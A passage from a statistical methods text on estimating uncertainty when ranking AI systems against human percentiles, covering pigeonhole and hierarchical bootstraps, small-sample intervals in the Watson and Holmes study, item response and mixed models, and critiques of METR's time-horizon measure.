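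Drawing rows and columns independently is called the pigeonhole bootstrap. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) compares it with the naive approach of drawing single answers from the whole table. In the invented study, the naive approach would treat the adults' 80,000 answers as independent and give their mean accuracy a standard error of 0.0017. Accounting for the differences between people alone gives a standard error of 0.0085, five times as large.

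No bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for a table like this, as Peter McCullagh proved in 2000. The pigeonhole version errs on the side of caution. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, who work with brain recordings, explain that it counts some of the noise three times. This is the noise specific to one person's response to one stimulus. It enters once through the draw of people, again through the draw of stimuli, and a third time through the combination. They cancel the surplus by running three bootstraps:

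corrected variance = 2 × (variance from drawing people only + variance from drawing stimuli only) − variance from drawing both

With 80,000 human answers, the surplus hardly affects the human average, so the invented study doesn't need the correction. The correction matters more in small studies.

### The same tasks for people and system

Step 5 scores people and the system on the same drawn items. The table shows why, using the system's eight task accuracies from earlier and invented averages for the 200 adults.

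| Task | System | Average person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.58 | +0.12 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.70 | +0.04 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.62 | +0.16 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.74 | +0.08 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.62 | +0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.134 | 0.089 | 0.080 |

Tasks 1 and 2 are hard for both people and the system. A resample that includes them several times lowers both accuracies, so the system's lead changes less than its accuracy does. Across tasks, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.134 for the system's accuracy.

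If the evaluator drew separate sets of tasks for the people and the system, often only the people or only the system would get the hard tasks. The standard deviation of the difference would then be √(0.134² + 0.089²) = 0.161, twice the correct figure.

Several recent comparisons of people and models use shared draws. *EgoIntent* (2026), a test of video understanding with 320 short steps from 32 videos, resampled whole videos and recalculated the gap between people and models on each draw. *MuSeToM* (2026) did the same with 221 stories, and people outperformed all 18 models. Neither calculation includes the uncertainty from the choice of people, and MuSeToM had only three human evaluations. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) resampled both participants and scenes, and used the same draws for all models.

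The principle applies to people too. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), a study of 67 participants, compared versions of a medical test on the same resampled participants so that the variation affecting both versions would cancel.

### The interval for the running example

With only eight tasks, a formula is safer than the bootstrap, for reasons given in the next part. It is easiest to work with the system's lead of 0.08 over the average person and convert to a percentile at the end.

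- Tasks: the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.08, so its standard error is 0.08 / √8 = 0.0283.
- Runs: the five runs had a standard deviation of 0.012. Five runs give only a rough estimate, so a cautious evaluator might use 0.015, which gives 0.015 / √5 = 0.0067.
- People: the counting error from 200 people was 3.1 percentile points. Near an accuracy of 0.70, each point of accuracy is worth about 2.7 percentile points, so this error is equivalent to 0.0115 in accuracy.

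Independent errors add as variances:

combined standard error = √(0.0283² + 0.0067² + 0.0115²) = 0.0313

With eight tasks, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.365. Applying it to the whole standard error is slightly cautious, since the parts from people and runs rest on different numbers of units. The 95% interval for the lead is therefore 0.08 plus or minus 0.074, or 0.006 to 0.154. Dividing by the standard deviation between people, 0.12, puts the system between 0.05 and 1.28 standard deviations above the average person. If human scores follow a bell curve, that is from about the 52nd to the 90th percentile.

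That interval is more than three times as wide as the one from counting people, 69% to 80%. It only just supports the claim that the system is better at reasoning than the median adult, and it does not show that the system is in the top quarter or even the top third. It is narrower than the 40% to 94% obtained by converting the system's accuracy interval while holding people's scores fixed. If the evaluator had drawn separate tasks for people and the system, the interval would have been 31% to 97%, which would not have supported even the claim about the median.

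### Too few people, tasks or runs

The bootstrap standard error of an average of n units is too small by a factor of √((n − 1) / n), as *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains. The shortfall is 6% with 8 tasks and 11% with 5 runs. It depends on the size of each group that the evaluator draws from, not on the total number of units, and running more bootstrap rounds does not reduce it. The same paper describes a British survey of welfare fraud with two people in each stratum, for which the bootstrap standard error would have been about 30% too small.

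The usual percentile interval also doesn't include the larger multiplier required for a small sample. Together, these two problems would make the task part of the invented system's interval almost a quarter narrower.

Step 3 has the opposite effect and makes the interval too wide. The eight task averages already contain some noise from having only 50 items each, and drawing new items within each task adds that noise again. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same double counting when they drew programming problems and then runs within each problem. It widened their intervals by at most 5%, and in simulations with 99 problems the intervals contained the true value 95% to 96% of the time.

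Suppose that item noise accounts for 0.002 of the 0.0064 variance between tasks in the invented study. The full joint bootstrap would then give about 55% to 89%, fairly close to the formula's 52% to 90%. Without step 3, it would give 57% to 87%. The errors in the full version happen to partly cancel here, but they may not in another study.

*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap works for many statistics besides averages. But the proof applies as the number of units of every kind grows without limit, so it gives little assurance that the method works with eight tasks, and even less with five people.

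### The Watson and Holmes study

One published study, *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026), combines people, questions and runs in an interval for a percentile. It turns a detective board game into a test of reasoning. The player reads the opening of a case, then visits its locations one at a time, answering the case questions again after each visit. Answers earn 0 to 3 points, and the overall score rewards solving a case early as well as correctly.

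Five computer science undergraduates at University College London each played 11 cases with a total of 37 questions. Two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, played every case five times. Both models are from 2025, so their standings are outdated, but the method is still instructive.

Leelawat and Griffin fitted a bell curve to the five players' scores and used it to estimate each model's percentile. They then bootstrapped the people, the questions and the runs, first separately and then together.

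| Resampled | GPT-5 (best estimate 98%) | GPT-4.1 (best estimate 53%) |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 93% to 100% | 1% to 82% |
| Questions only | 90% to 100% | 34% to 71% |
| Runs only | 96% to 98% | 45% to 61% |
| All three | 86% to 100% | 0% to 91% |

The paper's best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile, with 95% confidence that it was at the 86th or higher. Reporting both figures is better practice than is usual in human comparisons, but a sample of five people cannot support a lower bound as high as the 86th percentile.

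#### What five people can support

The five players scored 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80, and GPT-5 averaged 2.10. GPT-5 beat all five, so the counting method gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/5), or about the 55th percentile.

Assuming a bell curve raises the lower bound, but not to 86%. The non-central t method described earlier, applied to the five published scores, gives a 95% interval from about 63% to above 99.9%. Like the first row of the table, this interval accounts only for the choice of people. The corresponding bootstrap interval started at 93%. Including the uncertainty from questions and runs would make the t interval even wider.

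The best estimate is also too high. The published percentiles match a standard deviation calculated by dividing by five instead of the usual four, which makes the players look more alike than they probably are. Crawford and Howell's formula, which corrects for the small sample, gives GPT-5 about 92%.

The bootstrap interval is so narrow because every resample contains only copies of the same five players. Even the least favorable resample, with the best player four times and the weakest once, would place GPT-5 at about the 88th percentile or higher. A third of resamples omit the weakest player. The remaining scores are then close together, so GPT-5 appears far above all of them.

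For GPT-4.1, the bootstrap interval is too wide instead. GPT-4.1's score of 1.45 was close to the human average, and the non-central t interval is about 21% to 83%, while the bootstrap interval extends down to 1%. About 8% of resamples draw only from the three best players, whose scores lie between 1.55 and 1.80. A bell curve fitted to those scores is so narrow that GPT-4.1 falls below the 10th percentile. With five people, the bootstrap interval can be far too narrow or far too wide, so an evaluator can't reliably correct it by widening it.

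The same weakness affects the runs, though less seriously. A t interval for GPT-4.1's five-run average, with everything else fixed, would be about 40% to 65% instead of 45% to 61%.

#### Questions that share a case

The 37 questions come from 11 cases, so each case is a cluster. Leelawat and Griffin calculated the standard error as 0.89 / √37, or 0.15, which treats the questions as independent. They describe the bootstrap as drawing from the pool of 37 questions, so it apparently ignored the cases too.

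The grouping of questions into cases affects a percentile only if the difference between the model and the people varies from case to case. It probably does, because Leelawat and Griffin found that both models did worse relative to people on longer cases, and length is a property of the whole case. They do not report how strongly the differences within a case are correlated. If the correlation were 0.3, the interval from questions would be about 30% wider, and GPT-4.1's would grow from 34%–71% to roughly 29%–76%. Drawing whole cases instead of single questions would account for this correlation, although 11 cases are rather few.

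However, they seem to have scored people and models on the same sample of questions, as they should. If the error of 0.15 had affected only the model, GPT-4.1's interval from question sampling would have been about 20% to 84%.

GPT-5 outscored all five students by a clear margin. This makes it likely that GPT-5 was better at these cases than most students of this kind, but does not establish that it ranks in the top 14%.

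### Where to spend the testing budget

Leelawat and Griffin judged the uncertainty from people and from questions to be roughly equal. With the non-central t interval in place of the bootstrap, people are a far larger source of uncertainty than questions. An interval that allows only for the choice of people would need about 50 players, with the same average and spread, to have a lower bound of 93%. The typical case took a player an hour, so this would require about 550 hours of play instead of 55.

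In the invented study, by contrast, tasks contribute 82% of the combined variance, people 14% and runs 5%. The table shows how the interval would change with other designs, assuming one minute per item for each person, fixed standard deviations between people and between runs, and the split between task and item variance given above.

| People | Tasks | Items per task | Runs | Hours of people's time | 95% interval |
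|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 50 | 5 | 1,333 | 52% to 90% |
| 200 | 8 | 50 | 50 | 1,333 | 53% to 90% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 50 | 5 | 6,667 | 53% to 89% |
| 200 | 8 | 100 | 5 | 2,667 | 54% to 89% |
| 200 | 16 | 50 | 5 | 2,667 | 59% to 86% |
| 200 | 16 | 25 | 5 | 1,333 | 58% to 87% |
| 100 | 16 | 50 | 5 | 1,333 | 58% to 87% |
| 100 | 16 | 25 | 5 | 667 | 56% to 88% |

Testing 800 more people takes five times as much participant time and narrows the interval by about two percentile points. Even with an unlimited number of people, the interval would still run from 54% to 89%, because they would all be taking the same eight tasks. Adding eight tasks narrows it by 11 points. The last row is the most useful for an evaluator with little money. Halving the number of people and spreading the same 400 items over 16 tasks gives a narrower interval than the original, with half the participant time.

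If people's time were the only expense, the best design would have about one task for every four people, because the variance component is 0.0064 for tasks and about 0.027 for people. With the original 1,333 hours, that is about 20 tasks and 80 people. The interval is again 58% to 87%, so the exact split hardly matters. New tasks also cost money to design and check, which is a reason to use closer to 16 tasks.

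#### How many runs

Extra runs are easy to collect, but they can narrow an interval only so far. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each, and compared the variance between runs with the variance between problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times, so repeating them added little information. The study used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably make repetition more useful. In the invented study, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by about 2%.

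If an evaluator pools repeated runs and treats them as separate observations, the interval will be too narrow, because it is calculated as though each run used new problems. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true accuracy on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

They also derive the number of runs per problem that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

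best number of runs = √((run variance / problem variance) × (cost of a problem / cost of a run))

For their typical model, five runs were the best choice only if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as one run. That is quite plausible for problems that people have to write and verify. Repeated runs are much harder to justify when they come out of the same computing budget as new problems. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) tested AI systems that search for evidence before they answer. Having the model read each set of evidence five times instead of once reduced the number of questions that fit in the budget from 446 to 174.

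Two or three runs are worth doing in any case, because the evaluator cannot measure run-to-run variation from a single run. Zhou and colleagues recommend running a pilot of that size and using the rest of the budget for new problems.

#### Limits of a plan based on a pilot

All of these comparisons depend on the estimate of 0.08 for how much the system's lead varies between tasks. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only eight tasks, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.16. If the true value is 0.05, tasks would still be the largest source of error, but extra people would be worth considering. If it is 0.16, little except more tasks would help. The evaluator should therefore redo the comparisons after adding the first few new tasks, before paying for the rest.

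The balance between people and tasks also depends on where the system falls in the human range. Near the middle, 100 people are plenty, but for a claim about the 99th percentile the counting method needs at least 299, however many tasks there are. Halving the human sample is therefore a poor way to save money if the evaluator expects the system to beat almost everyone.

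## Statistical models of people, systems and tasks

The intervals for the invented study were based on averages, which count every item equally. Averages work well when all 200 adults and the system answer the same 400 items, but less well when different people answer different items. A statistical model describes the probability of each answer, given the respondent and the item. Because it uses the whole table of answers at once, it can be used when some answers are missing and often gives a narrower interval, though that interval is trustworthy only if the model's assumptions are roughly right.

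### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory is the standard family of such models in educational testing. As *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains, it estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items at the same time. A common version uses this equation:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the item separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a test-taker has a 73% chance of success if their ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, and a 27% chance if it is one unit below.

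The evaluator observes only right and wrong answers, and estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations by finding the values that make those answers most probable. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the evaluator has to choose a reference point for the scale. Giving human ability a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is convenient in a percentile study.

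The model can compare test-takers who answered different items. Suppose one person gets 70% right on items with a difficulty of −1, and another gets 40% right on items with a difficulty of +1. With a discrimination of 1, their estimated abilities are −0.15 and 0.59, so the second person appears more able despite the lower accuracy. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends the method for AI systems because new systems appear often and may face different sets of reasoning items. Some shared items or test-takers are still needed to put all the difficulties on one scale.

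It also matters why answers are missing. If the evaluator assigned items at random, the missing answers only reduce the amount of data. But if people skipped items they expected to get wrong, the model would overestimate their ability.

Test-takers with the same accuracy can differ in ability in this sense. Suppose a test has 20 items with a discrimination of 2 and 20 with a discrimination of 0.5, all with a difficulty of 0. One test-taker gets only the high-discrimination items right, and another gets only the low-discrimination items right. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but their estimated abilities are 0.86 and −0.86, or about the 81st and 19th percentiles of people. Such extreme patterns are rare, but smaller differences of this kind are normal. Switching from accuracy to ability therefore changes both what the percentile measures and how precise it is.

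### The mixed model in NIST's report

A mixed model combines quantities it treats as fixed, such as each system's ability, with quantities it treats as random draws, such as the difficulty of each item. With a discrimination of 1 for every item, the item response equation becomes a simple mixed model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b, with b drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Treating difficulty as a random draw lets the evaluator estimate generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on items beyond those in the test. The evaluator calculates it by averaging the probability of success over the bell curve of difficulties. For example, a system with an ability of 1.19 has a 77% chance on an item of average difficulty. If σ is 1.5, its generalized accuracy is only 70%, because very hard items lower the average more than very easy ones raise it.

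This equation is a generalized linear mixed model, a class that Keller and colleagues tested on simulated data and on answers from 22 language models. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy but intervals of different widths. The simple average gave the widest intervals, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Intervals from the third method, which averages several attempts per question without a regression model, fell in between.

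The mixed model's advantage probably comes partly from using all 22 systems' answers to estimate how much difficulty varies, whereas an average for one system uses only that system's answers. NIST says the result depends on the model being "well specified". A bell curve of difficulties may fit badly if, for instance, a benchmark contains a cluster of broken questions, but the model gives the evaluator some ways to check the fit.

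The model can also show why two equal scores differ in precision. The tested systems averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, systems answered each question more consistently across runs, but their success varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

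None of this removes the problem of having only eight tasks. A mixed model of the invented study that included items but not tasks would treat the 400 items as independent and repeat the naive formula's error. The evaluator has to add a random effect for tasks, but even then the data contain only eight draws of it.

Mixed models are especially useful for large, incomplete tables. Hardy and colleagues fitted one to 29,923 results covering 1,117 tasks, 54 models and 13 software frameworks, fewer than 4% of all possible combinations. Their model uses partial pooling, which pulls an estimate based on few answers toward the average of the others. Suppose the invented system had answered only 5 items of one task, all correctly. With the variances used earlier, partial pooling would put its accuracy on that task at about 0.78 instead of 1.00. The task's own results would have a weight of 27% in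 that estimate, compared with almost 80% if the system had answered 50 items.

### Reading a percentile from a common scale

If the evaluator fits the people and the system together, both have abilities on the same scale, and the percentile is the share of human abilities below the system's. A Bayesian version of the model starts from a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data, and updates it. The result is a distribution for every ability instead of a single estimate. The evaluator can turn it into an interval in three steps:

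1. Draw one plausible set of values for the system's ability and for the mean and standard deviation of human ability.
2. Calculate the percentage of that human population with an ability below the system's.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the percentages.

If human ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a draw of 0.5 for the system gives a standing of 69%, and a draw of 0.8 gives 79%.

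Counting how many people's best estimates from the model fall below the system overstates how unusual the system is, because partial pooling pulls those estimates closer together than people's true abilities are. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.7, a system truly at the 97.7th percentile ranked too low among people's raw scores, at about 95.3%, and would rank too high among their best estimates, at about 99.2%. Drawing whole populations avoids both errors if the model is right.

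When there are few tasks, the choice of prior noticeably affects the interval. The combined interval for the invented study ran from 52% to 90%. An evaluator whose prior treated the variation between tasks as exactly known would get 56% to 88% from the same data. This interval is narrower only because the evaluator assumed more knowledge of that variation than eight tasks can provide.

A common scale also requires that an item's difficulty be about the same for people and systems. If some items are hard for people but easy for systems, no single ability value describes the system properly.

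### A distribution for each ability

A single item often draws on several abilities, so a system that fails a long logical puzzle may have weak memory, weak reasoning, or both. Some multidimensional models also let one ability make up for another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* gives the example of recognizing a person by voice when image noise makes the face hard to see.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, distinguish 18 cognitive capabilities, including working memory and theory of mind (understanding what others think). For each capability, they wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for how much an item demands it, with 0 meaning not at all. They used a language model to label the items of existing benchmarks on these scales. A Bayesian model then uses a system's successes and failures on the labeled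 items to infer the level of demand at which the system starts to fail for each capability. They checked that the method could recover the known capabilities of simulated agents before profiling six AI systems. The systems' scores differed more between capabilities than between model families.

Keeping a full distribution for each capability is useful when the items cannot distinguish between two capabilities. If every item that demands a lot of memory also demands a lot of reasoning, a string of failures could result from weak memory and strong reasoning or from the reverse. The distributions for both capabilities are then wide, and a high value of one goes with a low value of the other, which two single numbers would hide. The evaluator needs items that demand much of one capability and little of the other, because more items that demand both would hardly reduce the uncertainty.

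Prunty and colleagues set the levels of demand by judgment, guided "intuitively" by the proportion of adults who would meet each one, from most adults at level 1 to only a small minority at level 5. They did not test a reference sample of people, so a system at level 4 in reasoning has no measured percentile. They suggest giving people subsets of the same labeled items, which could supply the human distribution if the sample were representative.

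### METR's time horizon

The best-documented example of how far results can depend on the model comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Its 50% time horizon is the human task length at which a system succeeds half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each system, METR fits this curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

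Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This equation is close to the item response equation, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR takes each task's difficulty from human times rather than estimating it from the systems' answers. The slope also belongs to the system rather than the item.

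The same curve gives the horizon for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes.

A time horizon compares an AI system with how long professionals take to complete tasks. Unlike a percentile, it does not count how many of those people the system would outperform. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, reports that the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. Because the horizon is also estimated from a finite set of people and tasks, it has the same sources of error as a percentile.

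#### The hierarchical bootstrap

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each system typically attempts each task eight times. To keep large families from dominating, every task gets a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single task, instead of 16 times. The interval comes from a bootstrap with several levels:

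1. Draw families, with replacement, from the 80.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks.
3. Within each drawn task, draw from the system's attempts.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.

The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded horizons. It accounts for variation across tasks and runs but not across people, because each task's human time stays the same in every round.

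The intervals are still wide. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares results from an older suite of 170 tasks and the current suite of 228. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes on the older suite, with an interval from 110 to 1,268, and 320 minutes on the current one, with an interval from 170 to 729. The current suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which narrowed the interval mostly at the upper end.

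### How the horizon depends on the analysis

METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had lowered the slopes of recent systems' curves and so inflated their 50% horizons. The correction cut some of those horizons by up to 20%. In March 2026, METR then examined what else could change its results and concluded that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The published intervals include this uncertainty.

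The shape of the curve is a smaller source of uncertainty that the intervals do not include. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but language models occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the system achieves 90%, the failures count heavily against that curve, and the best fit is a flatter one. With no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task duration.

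When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9. A strictly better record produced a lower estimate, so it is hard to treat the horizon as a plain measure of ability.

Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted each system's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system gave the best predictions, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each system added more noise than information.

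#### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. When METR left them out, most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few optimization tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, account for almost all of the drop. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed successfully.

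Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems. METR suspects that the new model is simply good at optimization. If so, the public tasks were fair evidence. But the suite is small enough that a handful of tasks, all testing a similar skill, added almost five hours to the estimate.

METR finds that most reasonable analyses give 50% horizons inside the published intervals, but the alternatives mostly lower the estimate. The interval describes how much the result would vary with other tasks, and it can be wide enough to contain the better estimates even when its center is too high.

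### Errors in the human times

Each task's human time is an estimate. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. When nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have times from people who completed them.

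In the March analysis, 80% of single human attempts fell within a factor of about 3 of the true task length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fell within a factor of 4. If four people complete a task, the geometric mean of their times should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length in 80% of cases. The estimated times can be badly wrong, as *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* shows. HCAST is the source of most of METR's tasks, and the contributor found that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version.

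Errors like these also bias horizons. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too long by chance. A system that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did, so the 50% horizons of the strongest systems are too high. The 80% horizons are too low, because they are more sensitive to tasks whose recorded times are too short.

METR estimated the size of the effect with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated the trend back to zero error. For example, if adding as much error as the data already contain multiplies the horizon by 1.56, the correction divides it by 1.56, a reduction of 36%, which is roughly what happened for Claude Opus 4.6.

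The size of the correction is very uncertain. Across simulations, the same amount of extra error raised Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%, which would correspond to reductions of 0% to 60%. METR roughly estimates a reduction of about 30% for frontier systems, though anything in that range is possible. A cruder check, capping every human time at eight hours, lowered recent systems' horizons by 10% to 15%.

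The table collects several of the March results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11h 59m |
| Same slope for all systems | about 8h 20m |
| Standard curve, corrected for error in human times | 7h 38m |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7h 11m |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, corrected for error in human times | 5h 20m |

The correction makes the choice of curve matter much less. With it, the standard curve and the common-slope curve differ by only 13 minutes when fitted to all tasks.

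#### Carrying the error through

In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead included the uncertainty in human times in the interval itself and found that the intervals grew by 14%. This is compatible with METR's correction of about 30%, which moves the center of the interval rather than changing its width. The width grows so little because errors on different tasks partly cancel, and the choice of tasks already makes the interval wide.

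Errors in the same direction are more serious. The curve depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if every human time is double its true value, every horizon is too, and a bootstrap over tasks can't detect the error. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a shared error as large as the typical difference between people moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error doesn't change the doubling time of horizons, which changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

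Leaving out failed human attempts could produce a shared error. Suppose three engineers finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two others give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours. Counting the other two as needing at least 8 hours raises the mean to at least 4.3 hours. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, so it could offset much or all of the reduction that METR's correction suggests.

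A member of METR's team has defended leaving out these attempts on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. That is a fair objection to treating every failure as evidence of a longer task, but leaving out all of them goes too far. Whether the 50% horizons are too high or too low overall therefore depends partly on why people gave up, and cannot be determined from the successful times alone.

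### Critics and replies

*how to game the metr plot* objects that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range containing the time horizons of the leading 2025 systems. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its system's time horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. A reply to the post cites six years of steady growth in time horizons and similar trends in other datasets.

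METR's defense is similar. One of its team members wrote that the slope of the long-run trend was the main result, and that nobody should read much into a system being 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. This defends the trend better than it defends any single system's horizon. The critics' point about the small number of tasks still applies to capability estimates, because each one is about a single system.

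Another objection is that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the relationship on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They kept human time as a predictor but added effects for each task and task family, and let difficulty rise with time along a flexible curve:

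difficulty = f(log human time) + family effect + task effect

Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The new model also predicted held-out results better overall than a logistic curve with one slope for all systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth and regard human time as a good guide to difficulty outside the flat region.

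The 80% horizon is more contested. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that it overstates current ability by about a factor of ten, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. A factor of ten is probably too high. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, including the unusually hard ones, so the curve already reflects some of this variation. The paper's model also treats human times as exact, so when a task's recorded time is too short, the task looks unusually hard and the model counts the error as real variation in difficulty. METR's March analysis suggests instead that the 80% horizons are perhaps 20% too low. To estimate a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

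A fixed success rate also doesn't account for how often people fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead estimates the longest task at which a system is at least as reliable as the people METR tested. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It is more like a percentile, since people and systems are held to the same standard. But it depends heavily on the failed human attempts. If many people gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty, the estimate of human reliability is too low, and systems match it too easily.

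METR accepts that its numbers apply only to certain kinds of work. The same method gave time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require vision than for software tasks.

### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing suite because the best systems could do almost all the tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public systems' capabilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

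The gap between Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and a newer system's horizon on the new tasks may reflect the change in tasks as well as progress. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and described the change as a natural result of updating the suite without rigid rules for selecting tasks.

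The update also includes work that software cannot check. In one exercise that Newsroom America describes, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. For work like this, human judges add to the error that already comes from tasks and human times. A longer time horizon on checkable software tasks also does little to predict how well a system will do.

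## Claims about several faculties or several systems

A cognitive profile contains ten standings, and people will usually want to make claims about several at once. Burnell and colleagues give three examples: a system may be below the human median in at least one faculty, above it in all ten, or at the 99th percentile in all ten. Chance errors make the first claim too easy to support and the other two very hard to support, so each claim needs its own calculation.

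### Above the median in every faculty

To show that a system is above the median in all ten faculties, the evaluator calculates a 95% lower bound for each standing and checks that every bound exceeds 50%. In the invented study, the lower bound for reasoning is about 57% after allowing for uncertainty from people, tasks and runs, so reasoning would pass.

Claiming that a system stands above 50% in all ten faculties requires no stricter bounds than claiming it for one. The evaluator makes the claim only if all ten 95% lower bounds exceed 50%. Suppose the claim is false because the system's true standing in memory is 50% or lower. The evaluator can then make the claim only if the lower bound for memory exceeds the true value, which happens in at most 5% of studies. The chance of a false claim is therefore at most 5%, whatever happens in the other nine faculties. Statisticians call this an intersection-union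 test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proves the same result for companies that test a product change on several measures.

By the same argument, the smallest of the ten lower bounds is a valid 95% lower bound for the system's weakest faculty. The evaluator can take each bound from the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval if the interval leaves a 5% chance of error on each side. Some 90% intervals do not, and Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, call it a misconception that 5% tests generally correspond to 90% intervals.

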